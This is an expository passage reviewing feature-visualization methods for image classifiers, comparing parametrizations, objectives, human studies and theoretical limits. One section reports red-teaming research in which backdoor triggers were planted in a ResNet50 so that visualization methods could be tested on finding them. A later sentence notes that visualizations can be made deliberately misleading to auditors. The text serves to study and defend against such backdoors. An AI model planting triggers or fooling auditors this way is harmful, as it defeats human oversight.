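Drawing many samples is one proposed way to tell which details matter to the unit. If the bird appears in every sample and the background keeps changing, the background probably doesn't matter much. This works for details that vary in the prior but fails for details that nearly always occur together, since a generator whose training images show mowers only on grass will put grass in every sample. A detail that stays constant may therefore come from the unit or from the prior.

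A better comparison is to count branches in the guided samples and in unguided images of birds from the same generator. If the unit responds slightly to branches, so that a branch adds 1 to the activation, then at $\beta = 1$ the odds of a branch rise from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and 92% of the guided birds have one. A clear excess in the guided samples would suggest that the unit responds to branches or to something that goes with them, although with EnergyDPS the approximation could also cause some of the excess.

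**Editing the image** tests a detail more directly. A researcher removes the detail, runs the network again and measures how much the activation falls. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a case where generated images led to such a test. They used a generator to search for images that a captioning network would describe as "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without any birds. They then removed the bird from a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned one. The generated images suggested that the network associated branches with birds, and the edited photograph confirmed this without using the generator.

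**Comparing units under one generator** removes any effect that is the same for all of them. If grass appears for "lawn mower" and also for units unrelated to lawns, the generator probably tends to produce grass whatever the unit. The experiment with cut-up photographs used this comparison. But it can't remove a generator bias that depends on the object, such as adding grass only beneath mowers.

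**Comparing generators** can expose those habits if the generators have different ones. Two generators trained on ImageNet will both have learned to put mowers on grass, so their agreement about grass is weak evidence about the network. Agreement is stronger evidence when the generators differ in their training photographs or in the kinds of image they draw easily. None of these checks can reveal a pattern that every generator fails to draw. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss evidence that looks unnatural but matters to the network. Such evidence could include the fine static that plain pixel optimization easily finds.

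### One neuron, two generators

Neuroscientists have used the same kind of search on living brains, where nobody can compute a gradient. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed generated images to awake macaques and recorded how strongly neurons in the visual cortex fired. A genetic algorithm then recombined and mutated the most successful codes to produce the next set of images. The evolved images made neurons fire more than large numbers of natural images did. A new image's similarity to a neuron's evolved images also predicted the neuron's response to it. This is useful evidence about the generator's influence, because details that the generator added and the neuron ignored would not help predict the response.

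The generator in this line of work, like the one in the 2016 experiments, inverts CaffeNet's fc6 layer. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that it is more expressive than a conventional GAN because it can draw many combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures that don't resemble any object. An object in one of its images is therefore less likely to be there because the generator can draw little else.

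In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), Wang and Ponce compared two generators by running an image search with each on the same neuron at the same time. One search used DeePSim, a generator of the fc6-inverting kind, which produces textured patterns without coherent objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces photorealistic objects. Each search had its own optimizer and scored each image by the neuron's average firing rate shortly after the image appeared. The monkeys saw each image for a tenth of a second, with images from both searches in random order, so a change in the monkey's attention or the recording quality would affect both searches alike.

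The recordings came from V1, an early visual area; V4, an intermediate one; and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), a later one. According to the abstract on the project's page, neurons in V1 and V4 aligned more strongly with the texture generator. Many PIT neurons responded equally well to the best images from both generators, and those images shared local motifs rather than whole objects. Alignment with objects emerged later in the neurons' responses.

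A PIT neuron could respond as strongly to a DeePSim image without a complete object as to its best BigGAN image, which contained one. The motif that appeared in both images is a better candidate for what the neuron detects, and the rest of the object probably came from BigGAN. A researcher who used only BigGAN might have concluded that the neuron detects the whole object.

When one generator does worse, the explanation is less clear. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* explains that a neuron can guide the search more easily if its preferences line up with a simple direction in the generator's codes than if the relationship is more complicated. A weak result from BigGAN for a V1 neuron could therefore mean that BigGAN can't draw the right pattern, or that the search didn't find the code for it. The fitting test from the end of the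 previous section, with the DeePSim image as BigGAN's target, would help separate these explanations.

The same design would be easier to run on an artificial network, where gradients are available and activations don't vary when the same image is shown again. A researcher could optimize an image for each unit with both generators until the activations matched, then cut out the patterns that the two images share and test them on plain backgrounds. If a shared pattern alone produced most of the original activation, the researcher could discount much of the surrounding scene.

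## What scores and human studies show when the method changes

Most comparisons of feature visualization methods change several things at once, such as the parametrization, the random transformations, the optimizer and sometimes the objective, so a better result for a new method doesn't show that its parametrization is better. A few experiments come close to changing only the parametrization, and their results vary with the network and the test.

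### Pixels against Fourier coefficients

Fel and colleagues made 500 visualizations for each of three classifiers by optimizing pixels, and 500 more by optimizing scaled Fourier coefficients. Every image raised the logit of an ImageNet class, and both methods used the same ten random transformations from the *Lucid* library.

They scored the results in three ways. One is the plausibility score used in their ablation study, which measures the distance inside the network between the results and photographs of the class, so lower is better.

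The FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the visualizations with photographs by the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of their features in another classifier, Inception v3:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_v - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscript $v$ stands for visualizations and $r$ for real photographs. With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A set of nearly identical pictures can therefore get a better (lower) FID than a varied set. For example, if photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, visualizations that all have the value 0 get an FID of 1, while visualizations with a standard deviation of 1 but a mean of 2 get an FID of 4.

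Transferability is the percentage of visualizations that other classifiers assign to the intended class. The table gives the average over the six other classifiers that Fel and colleagues used. They did not report this score for pixels.

| Network | Score | Pixels | Scaled Fourier | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Plausibility (lower is better) | 1,866 | 1,815 | 1,473 |
| | FID (lower is better) | 247.1 | 250.3 | 230.7 |
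| | Transferability | – | 40% | 81% |
| ViT | Plausibility | 1,920 | 1,817 | 1,097 |
| | FID | 268.6 | 257.8 | 241.7 |
| | Transferability | – | 40% | 64% |
| ResNetV2 | Plausibility | 1,933 | 1,837 | 1,248 |
| | FID | 346.4 | 318.2 | 312.7 |
| | Transferability | – | 38% | 91% |

Fourier coefficients did slightly better than pixels in five of the six comparisons, lowering the plausibility score by 3% to 5%. The exception was FID on FlexiViT, where pixels did better, with 247.12 against 250.25. That gap of about 3 points is too small to mean much, because the same paper's ablation study reports an FID of 259.0 for the Fourier method on FlexiViT, almost 9 points higher than in this comparison.

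If the Fourier version also used decorrelated colour, as the standard recipe does, the comparison changed colour as well as spatial frequency. It is still the most direct measurement of what switching from pixels to Fourier coefficients achieves when both methods have strong transformations. The switch made little difference to these scores, although the pictures can look very different to a person.

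MACO, the phase-only Fourier method, did better than the other two methods on every score reported. But its transformations, optimizer and step count also differed, so the fixed amplitudes may account for only part of the improvement.

### Free against fixed amplitudes

A later comparison helps separate these causes. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran MACO and the Fourier method with the same crops, noise and optimizer settings, so the main difference was whether the amplitudes could change. They made three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on five networks and recorded how often the network itself assigned an image to the intended class, and how often CLIP did so when given written descriptions of all the classes. The table also includes their own method, VITAL, which uses a different objective.

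| Network | Own network: Fourier | Own network: MACO | Own network: VITAL | CLIP: Fourier | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 99.97% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% |

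Fixing the amplitudes improved results on four of the five networks and worsened them on DenseNet121, as measured by each network's own classifications. For all five, CLIP recognized more of the MACO images than of those made without fixed amplitudes, but never more than 18%, compared with 65% to 71% of real ImageNet photographs.

The shared settings may have favoured MACO, because the same learning rate affects the two parametrizations differently. A rate of 1.0 suits an angle, but it is twenty times the usual rate for a Fourier coefficient. At that rate, a coefficient whose gradient keeps its sign moves as far in 128 steps as it would in a full standard run of 2,560. The frequency weights then do little to limit fine detail, and colours saturate early.

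The network doesn't classify most images optimized to raise a class score as that class. One likely reason is that raising one class's logit can also raise the logits of similar classes, such as the hartebeest and the impala. The random crops probably matter too, because the network processed only small, noisy pieces of the canvas during optimization. A piece that looks right on its own can be one of many copies in the full image.

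Canvas size had a larger effect than the amplitudes. When Görgün and colleagues enlarged the canvas from 224 to 1,024 pixels across, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 29.4% to 2.1% for MACO and from 21.3% to 3.4% for Fourier, so Fourier scored higher at the larger size. Yet they found the larger MACO images easier to read than the smaller ones.

The FID also depends on which network supplies the features. For ConvNeXt, MACO had a lower, and so better, FID than Fourier when ResNet50 supplied them (369.6 versus 453.9), but a higher one when ConvNeXt did (62.6 versus 59.6). The ranking reversed in the same way for ViT-L-32.

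Fourier did better on hidden units. For 90 of them in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly each unit responded to visualizations and to the 50 photographs that activated it most. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random visualization activates the unit more than a random photograph from those 50. It was 0.31 for Fourier, 0.26 for MACO and 0.56 for VITAL. So Fourier and MACO images usually activated the unit less than the top photographs did, even though they were optimized to activate it. The crops and noise, which lower the activation, presumably account for much of this.

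### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL's near-perfect accuracy comes from a different objective. Instead of raising one activation, it makes the activations inside the network resemble those that real photographs produce. For a class, the program works as follows:

1. Choose 50 random training photographs of the class and run them through the network.
2. For each channel in several layers, sort each photograph's activations from lowest to highest and average the sorted lists.
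3. Run the current visualization through the network and rank its activations in the same channel.
4. Give the lowest activation the lowest value in the averaged list as its target, the next lowest the next value, and so on.
5. Change the image to reduce the squared differences between activations and targets.

For example, suppose a channel has four positions, and two photographs give the sorted lists (0, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 4, 4). Their average is (0, 0, 2, 4). If the visualization's activations are (5, 1, 3, 9), the targets are (2, 0, 0, 4). The highest activation stays at the same position, but all four activations must decrease.

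The targets specify how many positions should respond strongly, but not where. This discourages repetition, because an image covered in eyes activates an eye detector almost everywhere, while a photograph activates it in one or two places.

For hidden units, the reference images are small patches of photographs that strongly activate the unit. Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, which they compute by tracing the unit's response back through the network. Without this weighting, grass around a bird could appear in the picture of a beak detector just because the patches contain grass.

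For VITAL, Görgün and colleagues describe optimizing a randomly initialized image with jitter and, in some runs, light smoothness penalties, but no Fourier transform or generator. VITAL's large advantage over MACO is therefore good evidence that the objective can matter more than the parametrization, though it doesn't support any particular way of encoding the image.

VITAL has an advantage on realism scores because it optimizes something close to what they measure. The FID compares the features of visualizations with those of photographs, and VITAL adjusts an image until its features match those of real images. A copy of a training photograph would score even better, but it would show nothing that dataset examples don't already show. For a similar reason, Fel and colleagues excluded generative priors from their benchmark. A generator trained on photographs would inevitably get a better FID.

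In Görgün and colleagues' experiments on ResNet50, using 5 reference photographs per class instead of 50 improved the FID from 58.8 to 40.3 but lowered the share of images that CLIP recognized from 66.6% to 57.6%. Averaging over fewer photographs probably lets the generated image follow individual photographs more closely.

In another test, the reference set included photographs from outside the class. With 20 of these, CLIP recognized only 47.3% of the visualizations and the FID rose to 113.3, yet ResNet50 still assigned 99.93% of them to the intended class. The images had become much worse, but this didn't show in the network's own classifications. We therefore can't use an accuracy near 100% to determine which details came from the network and which from the chosen photographs.

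The results for DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score while also matching feature statistics, are another reason for caution. On ResNet50, it reached 100% accuracy and a better FID than VITAL (35.8 against 58.8), but CLIP recognized only 29.9% of the images.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

A visualization that helps people understand a unit better should also help them predict what activates it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this for channels in GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it very weakly. These images were either Fourier visualizations made with the standard recipe or photographs. People then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly.

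People chose correctly 82% of the time with the visualizations and 92% with the photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and without any images they did little better than that. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more confident. There were only ten participants, but a second experiment with 23 found a larger gap, with 72% correct for visualizations and 91% for photographs.

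The second experiment also varied the number of images. People who saw a single strongly activating image scored 64% if it was a visualization and 73% if it was a photograph. Showing the full set of eighteen images raised the score by 8 points for visualizations and 18 points for photographs. One plausible explanation is that different visualizations of a channel look much alike, so extra ones add less information than extra photographs do.

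People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. Channels the method's creators had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

Photographs have an advantage in this test because the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. But they chose the two test photographs from opposite extremes of activation to make the task as easy as possible, so a person who noticed only a typical colour or background could often answer correctly. The experiment shows that Fourier visualizations contain useful information, but that a set of photographs usually contains more.

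In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues gave people the harder task of predicting which of two altered versions of an image would activate a unit more strongly. Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict the effect of changing an image.

Fel and colleagues adapted this design to compare MACO with the Fourier method. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked participants which version would activate a unit more strongly. One square covered the part that mattered most to the unit, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same object. The units were 19 output classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

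The analysis covered the answers of 174 people in four groups. One group saw Fourier images, one saw MACO images, one saw MACO images with the transparency mask, and one saw no images. Both MACO groups did significantly better than the Fourier group and the group without images. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the group without images.

Fel and colleagues report the differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. MACO without the mask raised the log-odds by 0.92 over no images and by 0.66 over Fourier images, so the Fourier images raised them by about 0.26 over no images. If people without images were right 60% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time with MACO and 66% with Fourier images. The Fourier images may well have helped a little, but their estimated benefit is only about twice the standard error of the other comparisons,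 which is not statistically significant after a correction for comparing four groups.

This result does not contradict Borowski and colleagues' finding, because their two test photographs showed different things, while Fel and colleagues used one photograph twice. The classes in Fel and colleagues' test were also familiar animals and objects, so people without visualizations could often guess which part mattered. In a pilot with 42 people and squares in easier positions, those without visualizations were right 83% of the time, so Fel and colleagues moved the squares.

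They conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and that the Fourier method does not, but their analysis does not fully support this. They estimated a single effect of each method across all three networks, after finding that a model with separate effects for each network fitted about equally well. The ViT was harder to predict overall than VGG16 or ResNet50, but the study does not separately estimate how much MACO helped with it.

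Görgün and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 42 people and four methods on ResNet50. Their Fourier images shared MACO's settings, so this version comes much closer to isolating the fixed amplitudes:

| Method | Correct, output classes | Correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

If each person judged one class image per method, as the design implies, people gave 38 correct answers with Fourier and 39 with MACO on output classes, and 110 and 112 out of 126 on hidden units. These results give no sign that fixed amplitudes alone help people. But the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because it used only four classes and nine hidden units, and most answers were right with every method. It also had no group without images, so some of the high scores may reflect an easy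 task.

A newer network may be harder to interpret with any method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues tested people on nine networks and found no benefit from larger models or larger training sets. The latest models seemed less interpretable than older ones. When a method that worked on GoogLeNet gives poor results on a recent network, the parametrization is only one possible reason.

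### Describing and rating the pictures

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well a picture fitted the name of its class, to rate how well a picture of a hidden unit matched image patches that strongly activate it, and to describe other pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks.

The matching task favours VITAL because it builds its picture of a hidden unit from the activations of patches like those in the task. A high rating shows that VITAL imitated them well. Telling people the class in advance also makes them more likely to see what they expect.

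The free descriptions are better evidence. A text model compared each description with the true class name, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion. So people could tell what the VITAL pictures showed. This doesn't show that they learned what the network relies on, since a person can correctly name a photograph of an espresso without learning anything about the "espresso" unit.

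Zhou and colleagues collected ratings for EnergyDPS, which steers a diffusion model towards images that activate a unit. For each of 100 sparse-autoencoder features of DINOv3, they showed raters four images from each method without saying which method had made them. The raters, four people and two AI models, described what the images had in common and rated how clear this was on a scale of 1 to 4.

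| Method | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All the raters preferred EnergyDPS, and the people rated it about a full point above the other two methods. Gemini rated MACO well above DiffExplainer, while the people and GPT-5.4 rated them almost equally. Automatic image-quality scores also ranked these two methods inconsistently. MACO scored higher on QualiCLIP (0.42 against 0.33), but DiffExplainer scored higher on NRQM (6.7 against 4.5).

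Raters' descriptions of the EnergyDPS images also agreed with one another slightly more, but raters can agree about a detail that the diffusion model added. The ratings come from a small pilot study, and the methods compared differ in prior, optimizer and transformations as well as parametrization.

### Finding an association that researchers planted

Researchers usually don't know what a unit detects, so they can't tell whether an interpretation is right. To avoid this problem, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve known associations, called trojans, in a ResNet50 by retraining it on ImageNet with a small share of the images altered or relabelled. Afterwards, the network usually classified a photograph with a smiley face pasted on it as a bullfrog, and often classified one that contained a fork as a cicada.

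Four of the triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a green star or a strawberry. Another four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as an apple or a sandwich. The other four were styles that changed the whole image, such as wood grain or elephant skin.

For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Four of the methods were feature visualizations made with the Lucent library. They targeted either the output unit for the wrong class or hidden units that strongly raised that unit's output. For each kind of target, Casper and colleagues made one set of images with Fourier coefficients and another with a CPPN, the small network that turns each pixel's position into a colour.

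The CPPN images for the output unit were among the four most useful of the nine methods. Both sets of Fourier images were among the least useful, and Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that they worked. The CPPN and Fourier images for the output unit were made with the same network, library and target, so the parametrization is the most likely cause of the difference between them.

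This ranking may still not hold in general. The two encodings may need different learning rates, and the team used existing code that sometimes failed on hidden units and produced only grey images. The triggers may also have suited CPPNs, which easily draw bold, smooth shapes like stars and smiley faces. No method reliably revealed the four styles, so the test gives little evidence about which parametrization shows texture best. A planted association also tends to be unusually strong, which probably makes it easier to find than an ordinary fault.

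Multiple-choice tests can also make a failed method look successful. Casper and colleagues suspect that some people who saw near-random noise picked the right style only because the noise resembled it more than the other options. Even so, no single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time.

Of the human studies described here, only the CPPN comparison and the 42-person test of MACO and Fourier come close to isolating the parametrization. People did clearly better with a CPPN than with Fourier coefficients, but hardly any better with MACO's fixed amplitudes than with free ones. The automatic comparisons that come closest are the one between pixels and Fourier coefficients under the same transformations and the matched test of free and fixed amplitudes. The other studies also changed the transformations, the prior or the objective.

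*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition in which Tagade and Rumbelow optimized pixels with very light penalties and random transformations. They correctly guessed three of four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot and a chair) but mistook the fourth, a potted plant, for a Christmas tree. An entry that retrained the image generator BigGAN found all four and set a new record on the public test. An entry that ranked written concepts and made no pictures also found all four.

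Tagade and Rumbelow had to change their objective because raising the class logit produced features of the real class instead of the planted trigger. A picture for "lawn mower" would tend to show mowers, even though a spoon also produced that label. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and rewarded differences between images, although the ordinary features still often dominated. A better parametrization alone would not have solved this, because images of mowers also satisfied the original objective.

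### One unit under different objectives

In *Feature Visualization*, a channel that appeared to detect dogs' heads looked like a fur detector after Olah and colleagues added a reward for differences between images. They changed the objective but kept the same network, channel and parametrization.

To measure the difference between images, they first computed a Gram matrix for each image,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y)\, h_j(x,y),$$

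where $h_i(x,y)$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. They then subtracted the cosine similarity between the matrices of every pair of images from the objective. The matrix records which channels respond together but not where, so moving the same dog's head to another corner earns almost nothing. The program has to find a different combination of textures and shapes that still activates the channel.

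The same method, which pushes images to differ from one another, produced several kinds of ball for one channel, and cats, foxes and car bodies for another. This push can also mislead by adding unrelated details, such as eyes. Features shared across the images are therefore better evidence of what a channel responds to than the contents of any single image.

Görgün and colleagues separated the subjects mixed together in a unit by changing the reference images. For one ResNet50 channel, a single MACO visualization combined mattresses with racing cars. They grouped the photograph patches that activate the channel and ran VITAL once for each group, which produced a separate picture of each subject.

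Faceted feature visualization, which Goh and colleagues (2021) applied to neurons in CLIP, adds a term to the objective that favours a chosen theme, such as faces, text or logos. The same neuron can then produce a portrait under one theme and written words under another. Because this term, like the diversity term, changes the objective, the differences between the pictures don't show how the choice of pixels or Fourier coefficients affects a visualization.

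## Whether the images reflect how the network treats natural images

According to *Feature Visualization*, the technique answers questions about what a network is "looking for". That phrase covers three different claims about an image:

- It excites the unit.
- It shows what excites the unit in natural images.
- It lets a person predict how the unit will respond to new images.

An image can meet one of these standards and fail the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

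### Evidence for each claim

To check that an image excites the unit, a researcher runs the image through the network without random transformations and compares the unit's activation with its activation on other images. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, using a model that predicts human brain activity from a video network's internal activations. They optimized Fourier coefficients to raise the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Their main image produced a predicted activity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a portrait photograph and about −0.02 for random noise.

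The image excites the predicted region about four times as much as the portrait does. Bladon and Bent point out that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. They also compared it with only one photograph, and others might come closer to matching it. An image can also excite another region more than the intended one. Their image for V3, an early visual area, raised predicted activity more in V4 (0.25) than in V3 (0.18), although the objective penalized activity elsewhere.

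Researchers need to test the unit on natural images to find out what in those images excites it. If the visualization shows this, its pattern should also appear in photographs that activate the unit, and removing the pattern from those photographs should lower the activation.

Testing whether visualizations help people predict a unit's response to new images requires experiments like the one by Borowski and colleagues, with a comparison group that sees no visualizations.

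Someone can predict a unit's responses well without having found what causes them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple classifiers to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, from the internal activations of a ResNet50. For each object, they then collected photographs that the classifier wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second classifier to detect such photographs. The second classifiers were trained without any examples of the object, yet they detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for guessing. They must have relied on things that tend to accompany the object. Similarly, a person who learned only that a horse unit's images contain fields could predict many of the unit's responses correctly.

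### The processing-path test

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether visualizations and photographs activate the same intermediate units. If a "cat" visualization shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate the network's paw and whisker detectors much as a photograph of a cat does.

They used Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, and visualized its output classes because the correct subject of each is known. The test had four steps:

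1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten visualizations of each, using Lucent's default Fourier parametrization and 512 steps.
2. Collect photographs of those classes and discard any that the network misclassifies.
3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in each of its 138 layers and sub-layers.
4. In each layer, measure how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a visualization and a photograph of the same class.

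The team used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if all the activations in a layer rank in the same order for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They used a sample because comparing every pair of validation photographs across all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years.

Correlations vary a lot between layers, so they put every layer on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

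Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of their class, and the other two terms are the averages for pairs of photographs from the same class and from different classes. A score of 1 means that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if in one layer photographs of the same class correlate at 0.30, photographs of different classes at 0.20, and visualizations with photographs of their own class at 0.22, the score is 0.2. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the same-class and different-class averages differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve over seven layers at a time.

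The scores were close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations for a cat visualization were no more similar to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were. The scores rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

One objection is that low-level differences are harmless, because a visualization with odd colours and textures may still show the right paws and whiskers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such differences would be fine in early layers, which mostly detect colours and textures. They reply that the mismatch continues into layers that *Feature Visualization* itself describes as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts, where a good visualization should resemble its class. This is a good answer for the middle layers, but it applies less to the last layers, where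 the similarity increases. Geirhos and colleagues note that similar activations there could still have arisen in different ways.

They also tested whether any unfamiliar image would give the same result. They recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same NINCO class still produced much more similar activations than a visualization and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. Being outside the training classes therefore does not by itself explain the result.

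However, NINCO's images are photographs, and visualizations differ from all photographs in contrast, colour and repetition. The test doesn't compare visualizations with photographs of *other* classes, a comparison that would show how much these general differences matter. In the example above, suppose visualizations correlated at 0.20 with photographs of their own class and at 0.10 with those of other classes. Their score would be 0, even though the gap between the two correlations would be as large as it is for photographs. The low scores show that the network processes visualizations unusually, but not that the visualizations lack the features of their class.

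Image layout may also affect the correlation, which compares activations at each position in a layer separately. An image with paws all over it can therefore score poorly against a photograph with one cat in the middle, even if both activate the paw detector. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing images would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

Even a visualization with a high score could mislead viewers about what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score high, but a viewer could think the unit responds to the cow.

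### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether any improved method of this kind could guarantee good predictions. Suppose a unit's response depends on one number $x$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of a pattern an image contains. Their proof uses pairs of functions like these:

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 0.5 \\ 2x - 1 & x > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le 0.5 \\ 1 & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

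| Amount of the pattern, $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response of unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, but they differ everywhere in between. Unit 1 stays at 0 until more than half of the pattern is present, while unit 2 reaches 1 once half is present. Someone who sees only the two extreme images and their activations cannot tell the units apart. At $x = 0.5$, any prediction they make is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units, so in the worst case they can do no better than guessing 0.5 without seeing the images.

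The argument does not depend on the flat stretches, which let an optimizer stop at other points with the same response. The functions $x^{10}$ and $1 - (1-x)^{10}$ each have a single minimum at 0 and a single maximum at 1, yet their values at $x = 0.5$ are about 0.001 and 0.999.

The theorem extends this to images with any number of pixels. It covers any rule that predicts a unit's activations from its two extreme images and their activations. For any such rule and any possible pair of extremes, there is a unit with those extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the unit's range on some image. This holds for units in neural networks, and even for functions that only increase. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the extremes cannot guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

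The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the extremes alone, but additional knowledge about the unit can restore one. In the example, if we knew that the response never changes faster than $x$ does, it would have to be a straight line from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, so the extremes would determine every value. Adversarial training discourages sharp changes, which may help, but a guarantee would need a known and fairly tight limit on how fast the response can change.

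This worst-case result shows that a misleading unit exists for every rule, but not how often training produces one. It also concerns the largest error on any possible image, and most possible images are static, for which nobody needs to predict activations. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn, but they leave open how common such units are. The theorem is compatible with studies in which people predict activations better than chance, because people's expectations may happen to suit the units in real networks.

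If simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes, units that are closer to linear should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues checked this for 84 units, using interpretability scores from an earlier human study. They started the optimization from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradients turned less at the beginning were easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). But interpretability had almost no correlation with how far the whole run departed from a straight line (0.02), so they call the evidence preliminary.

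A parametrization that can still produce every image doesn't change the extremes, but one that excludes some images can change them. If the search in the example covers only values of $x$ up to 0.5, the maximum is 0 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2, which distinguishes the two units. However, this search gives no information about larger values of $x$. Each restricted search adds a few known points, and different functions can still pass through all of them.

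Limiting an image's overall magnitude can be especially informative for a simple unit. Suppose two units compute $(3x_1 + x_2)/4$ and $(x_1 + 3x_2)/4$ from two pixels with values between 0 and 1. Both units respond most when both pixels are white and least when both are black, so their extreme images are identical. With the constraint $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, which is like the one in the early formulation by Erhan and colleagues, the best images are $(0.95, 0.32)$ and $(0.32, 0.95)$. These images are proportional to the units' weights, so they show which pixel matters more to each unit. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization can help with units that compute weighted sums, but they give no such guarantee for deep networks.

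Someone who controls a network can also deliberately make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, so auditors cannot rely on visualizations alone.

### Curve detectors

The best evidence that visualizations can be faithful comes from a family of simple units in the same network. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten units in an early layer called 3b. Each unit's visualization shows a curve facing a particular direction, and curves kept appearing even when the objective rewarded differences between images.

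The team then examined one unit, 3b:379, on pieces of photographs from across its whole range of activations. The pieces that activated it most contained curves like the one in the visualization. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred direction. Cammarata labelled over 800 pieces by hand without seeing their activations, and the labels separated clearly by activation.

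Many of the most activating pieces showed clocks, so the unit could have been a clock detector. To check, the team traced the activation back to units in the previous layer and found that the curves were responsible. But they displayed these units' contributions as feature visualizations, so the check was not fully independent of the method being tested.

The unit was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by how much it added to the unit's average output, and found that curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to faint curves missed during labelling and noisy images that activated the unit by mistake.

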